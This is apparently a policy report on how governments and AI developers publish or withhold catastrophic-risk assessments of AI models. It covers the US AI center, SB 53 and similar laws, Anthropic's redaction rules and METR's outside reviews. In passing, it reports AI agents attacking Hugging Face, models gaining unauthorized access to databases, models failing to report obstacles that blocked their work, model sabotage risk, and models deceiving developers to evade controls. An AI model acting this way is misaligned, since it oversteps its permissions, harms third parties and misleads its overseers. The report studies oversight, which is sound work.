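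Despite the halt, AISI published a joint assessment with the American center in July. It found that Kimi K3, another downloadable Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American models. But in November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

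Some work on methods has continued. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until February 22 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Scale AI, a private partner, worked with the center on a 600-question chemistry test and has published results for about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale described the test but withheld the data so that developers could not train on it.

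A report that a new model can break into company networks warns defenders, but it also advertises the model to criminals. The security reason for withholding such a report is strongest before the model's release, when the government might want time to warn software makers, and weaker once criminals can try the model themselves. An order to stop publishing all assessments goes well beyond these needs and covers reassuring results too.

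A tester that publishes selectively could reduce suspicion with little effort by listing every evaluation it has completed, with the date and broad subject. Suppose a center has tested 40 models and published five reports, all mild. Readers can't tell whether the other 35 were also mild. If the list showed that 12 of those 35 were about biology and that the center had classified all 12, Congress would at least know which evaluations to ask about.

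### The unpublished red-teaming study

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarized an investigation by Wired in August 2025.

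NIST never published the report. One of its contributors confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the timing, January 2025, the month President Trump took office. Wired's sources believed NIST feared a clash with the new administration. That account comes from participants and unnamed insiders, and NIST may instead have simply neglected the report during the change of government.

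There was a security reason to delay publication, since each of the 139 methods might have worked on a product people were using, and the companies needed time to respond. But the usual disclosure period for software flaws is 90 days, which would have ended in early 2025. NIST could also have published how the exercise worked, how often the teams succeeded and where its testing guidance had confused them, without describing the methods.

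Some of this became public anyway through *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, an October 2025 research paper that reviews the design and results of the exercise as part of a proposal for more public testing. Specialists therefore got the lessons about method roughly a year late, and few officials or buyers of AI systems are likely to read the paper.

### The secret rules for reviewing models

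The executive order that preceded the halt at the American center also created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials finished the rules at the end of July 2026. Only participating companies may see them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Outsiders need the government's rules for AI model release to make sense of a risk assessment, though the rules are not an assessment themselves. If the government lets a company release a model under secret rules, the public can't tell whether the model passed a demanding test or an easy one. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, sued four agencies on September 1 for documents on the rules. The government handed over 132 pages that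 month, which revealed very little.

In a letter on October 30, the government refused to release the remaining records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld 30 records, including the seven-page framework itself, and argued that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. It also withheld 28 messages that name "trusted partners", the organizations cleared to use a model before its release.

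Secrecy about the partners is easy to defend, because a list of organizations that hold an unreleased hacking model would give spies a list of targets. Hiding the rules is harder to justify. Someone who knew the threshold for review might design a model to stay just below it, but AI developers are best placed to do that, and the government has given the rules to the participating ones. The secrecy mainly affects legislators, researchers and allied governments. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that a White House spokesperson said the government would not broadcast information to everyone "just because things are unclassified". This is a defense of secrecy by default, which would justify withholding almost any document.

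### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also sponsor the International AI Safety Report, a public summary of the evidence on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the report. More than 100 experts contribute to it, as do advisers nominated by about 30 countries. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report covers the dangers that a national assessment would, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and sets out where experts disagree.

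Its readers do not have to trust any one government, and they can look up the research it cites. But it can only summarize published work. The 2026 edition acknowledges, in a passage quoted by ASIS International (an association of security professionals), that researchers who study how AI might help make weapons, or who publish the results, risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties. It also says that much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI, is classified.

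The public evidence therefore probably has its largest gaps where the danger is greatest. If governments publish their mild test results and keep the worst ones secret, even a fair summary of the public evidence will understate the risk. It could also overstate the risk, if the secret tests found that models fail at the practical steps of making a weapon. Bengio's team can't correct for either error. A participating government could help by telling the team whether its classified results broadly agree with the published ones, without revealing the classified results.

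### How outsiders get assessments released

Freedom of information laws have made governments release several of these documents, but slowly. Campaigners waited for the ecosystem assessment until about three months after its planned publication date, and the Cygnus report came out more than three years after officials had finished it. People also have to know that a document exists before they can request it, and British and American laws let officials withhold records of internal deliberation as well as secrets. The American emergency agency applied the exemption for deliberation to an assessment that it had already judged safe to release.

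A lawsuit that fails to obtain a document can still reveal some information. American agencies that withhold records in court usually have to list them and give a reason for each. The list in the AI case disclosed the framework's length and date, and showed that the government's main record of its legal authority was a draft executive order. A judge can then examine whether the reasons are valid, but no court had yet ruled on them in the documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed.

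Legislators can ask questions without naming a document. A written question led the British government to confirm that its AI risk register covers loss of control. In 2021 a House of Lords committee criticized the secrecy of the national assessment and asked for a presumption in favor of publication, and a more open register followed in 2023. In the United States, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the center had stopped publishing its AI testing reports, but the reports had not resumed by November. Congress had more success with a 2022 law that required an assessment of global catastrophic risks. RAND published one for the Department of Homeland Security in October 2024, covering AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

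Government auditors can read risk assessments that are withheld from the public. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the Department of Homeland Security's 2014 national risk assessment with the department's own criteria. It found that the department had not documented how it combined its analyses, so nobody could reproduce the results. The public learned that the assessment was weak without seeing any sensitive detail. Auditors could similarly check whether a government AI tester's published results were typical of its unpublished ones. But auditors choose their subjects months or years in advance, and few could evaluate a test of a model's biological skills without outside help.

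Leaks are faster than official releases. The Guardian had the Cygnus report five months before the government released it, while the information was still useful for managing the pandemic. The official copy later confirmed that the leaked one was genuine. Nobody has been able to check the ecosystem assessment this way, because the government has not released the fuller version. The person who leaks a document also decides alone what the public should see, and may not recognize a paragraph that would help an attacker. That gives officials a practical reason to publish a carefully redacted version early.

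## What does the law require AI developers to publish?

California was the first American state to require AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them require public reports on a model only when the developer releases it, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own staff can comply without telling the public what it found.

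### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company must still publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, but the report covers matters such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. If Larkfield earned $400 million last year, it could release its model without publishing anything about the uplift study.

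The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
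- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some large harms. If a gang directed a model through every step of shutting down hospital computers, the attack would seem to fall outside the second category, because people were overseeing the model. A hundred separate incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths, but none would reach the threshold. The law also doesn't define "expert-level" help. Larkfield's graduates did only somewhat better with the model, so the company could argue that its study found no catastrophic risk.

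SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a sensible test, and RAND asked much the same question about maps. But the worry about compilation applies here too, because a model may assemble public facts into something that nobody had published. The developer makes the first judgment about whether the assembled information is substantially similar to what was already public.

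### The framework and the release report

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of internal use, among other things. The company must review it every year. If it makes a material change, including one that weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

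When the company deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

The duty to summarize the assessments as well as the results helps readers interpret a missing assessment. In the earlier example of 100 companies, bad performers could hide among companies that had never tested their products. Under SB 53, if a release report includes no biological assessment, a reader can infer that the company either did none under its framework or broke the law.

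"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A release to a few chosen customers therefore counts, but giving outsiders a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not. A developer might try to postpone its report by calling a long trial with 50 companies an evaluation, though the attorney general could argue that evaluation was not the trial's primary purpose.

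### Redactions and omissions

The law lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These duties are clearly better than allowing unexplained redactions. But no official has to approve a redaction, and the developer doesn't have to send anyone the unredacted version. The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later investigation but doesn't make one more likely.

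The redaction rule also has less effect than it seems to, because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments. Suppose Larkfield's full assessment runs to 200 pages, one of which describes the way around its filter. If Larkfield published the whole document with that page blacked out, it would have to justify the redaction, but it could instead publish a five-page summary that left out the weakness without having to justify the omission.

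The remaining protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Larkfield would break this rule if it wrote that its filter had no known weaknesses when it knew of some, but probably not if it wrote that the filter reduces the risk. So the law gives a nervous company a reason to prefer a short summary to a redacted report, although readers would learn more from the redacted report. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to list the sections of the full assessment in each summary and mark the ones left out.

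### Risks from internal use

SB 53 also requires confidential reports on models that a company uses internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The legislature reasoned that disclosing the information might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

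Suppose Larkfield's staff start using a new model on January 1 and the company releases it on October 1. The office could have three summaries before the public gets its first one. If Larkfield never releases the model, the law requires no public report on it. Larkfield would have to explain in its framework how it manages internal risks in general, but not what it found when it assessed this model. Anthropic's August account of its internal "Model 2" therefore went beyond what SB 53 requires.

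There is a good case for withholding some of this material, such as a company's defenses against its own employees. But the exemption covers the whole summary, including an overall risk rating that would not help an attacker.

From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will not cover the internal-use summaries, and it may contain little information about incidents. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which can be property damage alone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

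A model that broke into another company's database without hurting anyone, causing enormous damage or deceiving its developer would probably not count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. Singer and his coauthors want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

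### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied most of the text of California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the grounds for redaction. The EU requires developers to disclose much more to its regulator than these states do, but less to the public.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
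| What the public gets | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report every year | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What the regulator gets | Summaries of internal-use assessments | The same | The same, plus the redacted audit report | The full report on each model |
| Public report on a model used only internally | None | None, unless the state adds a requirement | None | None |
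| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

**New York.** The governor signed the law in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the internal-use summaries to go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 expressly lets California's officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but its list does not mention these summaries.

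The New York office may also consider new publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require a short public statement about internal models without waiting for another law. Its annual report, due from 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the report could describe trends in the summaries as well as incidents.

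**Illinois.** The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each year a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and it may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes.

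Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with a section that includes the rule on redactions, so an auditor could report that a company had redacted a passage without a valid reason. Nobody has a duty to check this in California. But the company can redact the audit report before publishing it, and the state also receives the redacted copy. Officials who ask for access to the report may see only a redacted version. If a company and its auditor disagreed about a redaction, the company could redact the passage describing the disagreement, as long as it claimed one of the permitted grounds.

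The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include serious harm to public health and safety. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

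That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a report on each model. The developer must give the Commission's AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report describes the safeguards and their limitations, includes any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how the developer expects its models to change over the next six months. The developer must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

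Public access is much less certain. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards, and they don't have to mark or justify each removal. They can also skip the summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, an earlier one.

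The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer decides first. Outsiders found serious mistakes in the American reactor studies that the regulator had missed, which suggests that publication is nearly always necessary to assess a risk properly. The AI Office would therefore be right to insist on it, even if a developer argues that nobody else needs a summary once the Office has the full report.

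### Enforcement so far

The EU's rules applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. The AI Office can therefore check a developer's report against the model itself, a power that none of the three state laws expressly gives officials.

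The possible fines differ greatly. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, 3% is €300 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to publish risk summaries. A company that expected to lose a $50 million contract by publishing a bad result might save money by breaking the law, unless the attorney general could prove many violations or the lawsuit drove customers away.

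In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Outsiders could see that attack, but suing over a finding that a company left out of a summary would be much harder, because the attorney general would first have to learn that the finding existed.

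If a developer leaves a finding out of what it publishes, an employee is the person most likely to reveal it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or federal authorities. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across the omitted finding would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

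### Who sets the standard

Critics object that these laws let companies write the rules they must follow. SB 53 requires large developers to define danger thresholds but doesn't set any itself. It penalizes developers for failing to comply with their own frameworks, which rewards vague promises. Larkfield would break the law if it promised an uplift trial with 200 participants before each release and recruited only 150, but almost any testing would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing".

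The Illinois audits don't solve this. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check whether companies comply with their own standards. A careful company with a demanding framework could therefore get a worse audit than a careless company with a lax framework. Readers might also mistake a clean audit for a finding that the company's models are safe.

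Singer and colleagues defend California's approach in SB 53. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed early rules could lock in ineffective methods, while waiting to regulate could leave people exposed to serious dangers. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, choose their methods and disclose their evidence. Governments can then check the companies' claims and use the evidence to write better rules.

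The argument for flexibility is strong. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would probably now require some that are uninformative because every leading model passes or fails them. But its defenders aren't neutral. Singer also helped write the 2025 California report that first outlined this approach. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

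The argument about evidence is weaker, since little of what SB 53 collects is sure to reach the people who will write the later rules. Legislators will receive combined figures on incidents, but summaries of the assessments of internal models will stay with a few officials, who have no express power to demand the full assessments. The state could easily improve this by reporting how many internal-use assessments it received each year and how many raised a company's risk rating. With only a handful of large developers, readers might guess which company it was, but that information would be more useful to journalists than to anyone trying to build a weapon.

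### What investors learn

Securities law separately requires disclosure. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material risks of investing in it, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Once listed, it must also keep its disclosures up to date and announce material cyber incidents within four business days.

In its filing of October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The filing made public a fact about internal use, which SB 53 assigns to the confidential track. That fact matters to anyone worried that AI systems will soon build their own successors, a problem that Singer and colleagues want California to address.

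Investors are entitled to information about their own possible losses, which may be a small part of the total damage from a disaster. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, while the expected damage is $10 billion. SB 53, by contrast, excludes any fall in the value of shares when it counts damage.

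Securities law also doesn't require a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Companies usually give investors a long list of things that could go wrong, without saying how likely each one is. An investor who reads that a model could contribute to a catastrophe therefore can't tell how likely the company's scientists think that is.

### Proposals for stronger or weaker rules

Under recommendations made in California in November 2026, licensed verifiers would examine developers and send their unredacted findings to regulators. This would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law, under which the state gets a redacted copy. Officials could compare the redacted and unredacted versions and challenge any redaction that merely spared the company embarrassment. The risk of losing their licenses would also give verifiers a reason not to be too friendly to the companies they examined.

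A state office that held descriptions of unfixed weaknesses in several companies' safeguards would be an attractive target for spies. It would need secure storage and staff who could understand the findings, two of the conditions that Kolt and colleagues set for sharing sensitive material with governments. Regulators could lower the risk by reading the most hazardous passages on the verifier's premises, much as auditors in Illinois may have to read them on the developer's premises.

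Congress could replace the state rules altogether, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators, which would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

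Anthropic's June policy proposal includes regular public risk reports that need not wait for a model's release, so they could cover internal models that the state laws leave out. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the much more drastic Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, so it mainly concerns what companies may build.

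The effect of any federal override on publication would depend on its terms. If Congress replaced only the states' rules on incident reports, developers would still have to publish their frameworks and release summaries. If it replaced the state laws entirely and added no publication duties, American developers could again decide for themselves what to tell the public about catastrophic risk.

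## What do AI developers publish, and who checks what they withhold?

The law lets AI developers decide how much detail to include in a published summary and, at least at first, what to black out. The leading American companies publish a safety document with most of their major models. A few outside reviewers have read some of the withheld material, usually on terms that gave the company some control over what the reviewers could publish.

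### What the main developers publish

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports as well as system cards. The August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It includes results for Model 2, an internal model. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

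OpenAI discloses mainly through system cards and announcements at release, and these can include unflattering results. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Google DeepMind has split its disclosures between a short model card and a longer report under its safety framework, as with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Elon Musk's xAI also issues model cards, though its card for Grok 4 came out weeks after the model.

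Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It said that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot made the model available to download 12 days later, so outsiders can now run their own tests. They still can't see what the company knew about other dangers when it decided to release a model it can't withdraw.

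The three largest American developers make weak promises about outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes their frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI says it uses them "when available and feasible".

An outside reviewer can get companies to answer the same questions, whereas the companies' own documents rarely cover the same ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities and their internal use of AI. They let METR publish without their approval. METR stated that the report noted every company redaction that was important to its conclusions. But the report did not mark every place where supporting detail was missing.

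In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores measure what companies promised rather than what they later disclosed, and some are out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

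### Anthropic's rules on redaction

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 lists four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations (including contracts), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company can also redact for reasons not on the list. It gives notice of each redaction but warns that many of its justifications will be very general.

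Anthropic must give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July, it had to give it to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a minimally redacted version, because Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Two hundred readers are still far more than any outside review has had. These readers can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But they can't publish the redacted passages, and many presumably have a financial interest in the company's success.

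Anthropic can change these rules. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes for the board to approve. The company published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the February version a plan that rests on trust rather than a set of commitments. That is fair, but Anthropic has to publish each new version and list the changes, so readers can see when a standard has changed.

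In May, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons changed from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report concluded that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Readers told only that the models were below the threshold would have missed the more worrying finding about uplift.

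### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

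Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally made models the equivalent of 9 times larger each year, they would have to make them the equivalent of 81 times larger (9 × 9) in a year, not 18. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the work.

A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The responsible scaling officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects most of the board) can each decide on their own that a report meets this definition. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and the policy does not give the trust a similar say in that decision.

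The rule has a large gap, because "highly capable" refers only to AI research. Suppose Larkfield adopted the same policy and built a model that could help design a new pathogen but did little to speed up AI research. Larkfield could black out the whole biology chapter of its risk report without showing it to an outside reviewer. The trust can close this gap at Anthropic by requesting a review of any report. It gained that power in April 2026 but had not used it when the August report came out, according to The Next Web.

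When a review is compulsory, Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. They and their organization may not have a financial interest in the company. They receive a version in which Anthropic has redacted only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, and also answer four questions about the redactions:

- What kinds of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
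- Do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave in public?
- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Do any of them matter to the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

The last question is particularly useful because it lets a reviewer warn readers that a disputed conclusion depends on hidden evidence, without revealing that evidence. But the reviewers' criticism may arrive too late to affect a decision about releasing a model. They receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing the review before the board sees the report.

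### What reviewers found behind the redactions

METR was answering similar questions before the policy required anyone to. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a company trying to game the review.

In early 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own security. It concluded that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding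 of the risk. Because METR's objections were minor, readers have some reason to trust the other redactions in that report.

Outside review can also change a report. After reviewing the February risk report's section on automated research, METR published a second version of its review that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) promised to update the review again if the new public text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

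The August report was a harder case. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

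The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling is one of the ways a model can become "highly capable", which is one of the two requirements for a compulsory review. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what they called Anthropic's early warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the evaluators' findings, writing that it looked as if the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

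Anthropic had revised the threshold on July 8, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report. The new text clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only keeps progress going at its old speed. For example, suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools restored it. AI would then have doubled the speed of research without the model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that progress in this case might continue steadily instead of accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but less sense as a condition for outside review, since a company that depends so heavily on AI has a good deal to explain even if its progress is steady.

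It is hard to see how withholding the words "roughly two" protected anyone, since a rival would learn almost nothing more from them than from "not yet by a factor of 2". People who read only the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was, and only someone who had read both versions could point out the difference.

### The redacted evidence on faster research

METR published a second, more detailed study on the same day in November. Its researchers had interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data the company supplied over about 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI itself had caused much of the increase.

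METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

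Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

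His argument has some force. If rapid progress is dangerous, describing what causes it is an information hazard, because the likely readers are rival companies with the skill and money to use it. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and the public can't tell how much each reason contributed. The argument also gets stronger as AI research speeds up, so the public would see less evidence as the danger grew.

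The loss was worse because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A single reviewer can confirm a clear fact, such as whether a company ran a test, but people with different assumptions need to examine ambiguous evidence, as the critics of the American reactor studies did. Anthropic could have invited several groups to read the same material in confidence and publish their estimates separately, which would have revealed very little to rivals.

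### Reports that arrive late

In 2025, critics complained mainly that developers published safety documents after releasing the models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25 and published its model card about three weeks later, on April 16. In August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January but published detailed safety tests only in September, when *Nature* printed its paper on the model. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a frontier model.

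Reports that cover several models can be late in a different way. Anthropic's August 14 report covered its models only as of July 15, the earliest date the policy allowed. The next report could appear in mid-February and cover events up to mid-January. If a risk grew on July 16 and nothing triggered an earlier update, the public might not hear of it for about seven months.

The policy requires an earlier update in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model. The second covers internal models and gives Anthropic 30 days after it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analyzed in public. The company could delay that determination, and the American rule on disclosing cyber incidents has the same weakness. A deadline that ran from the first day of internal use would be easier for an employee or an outside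 reviewer to check.

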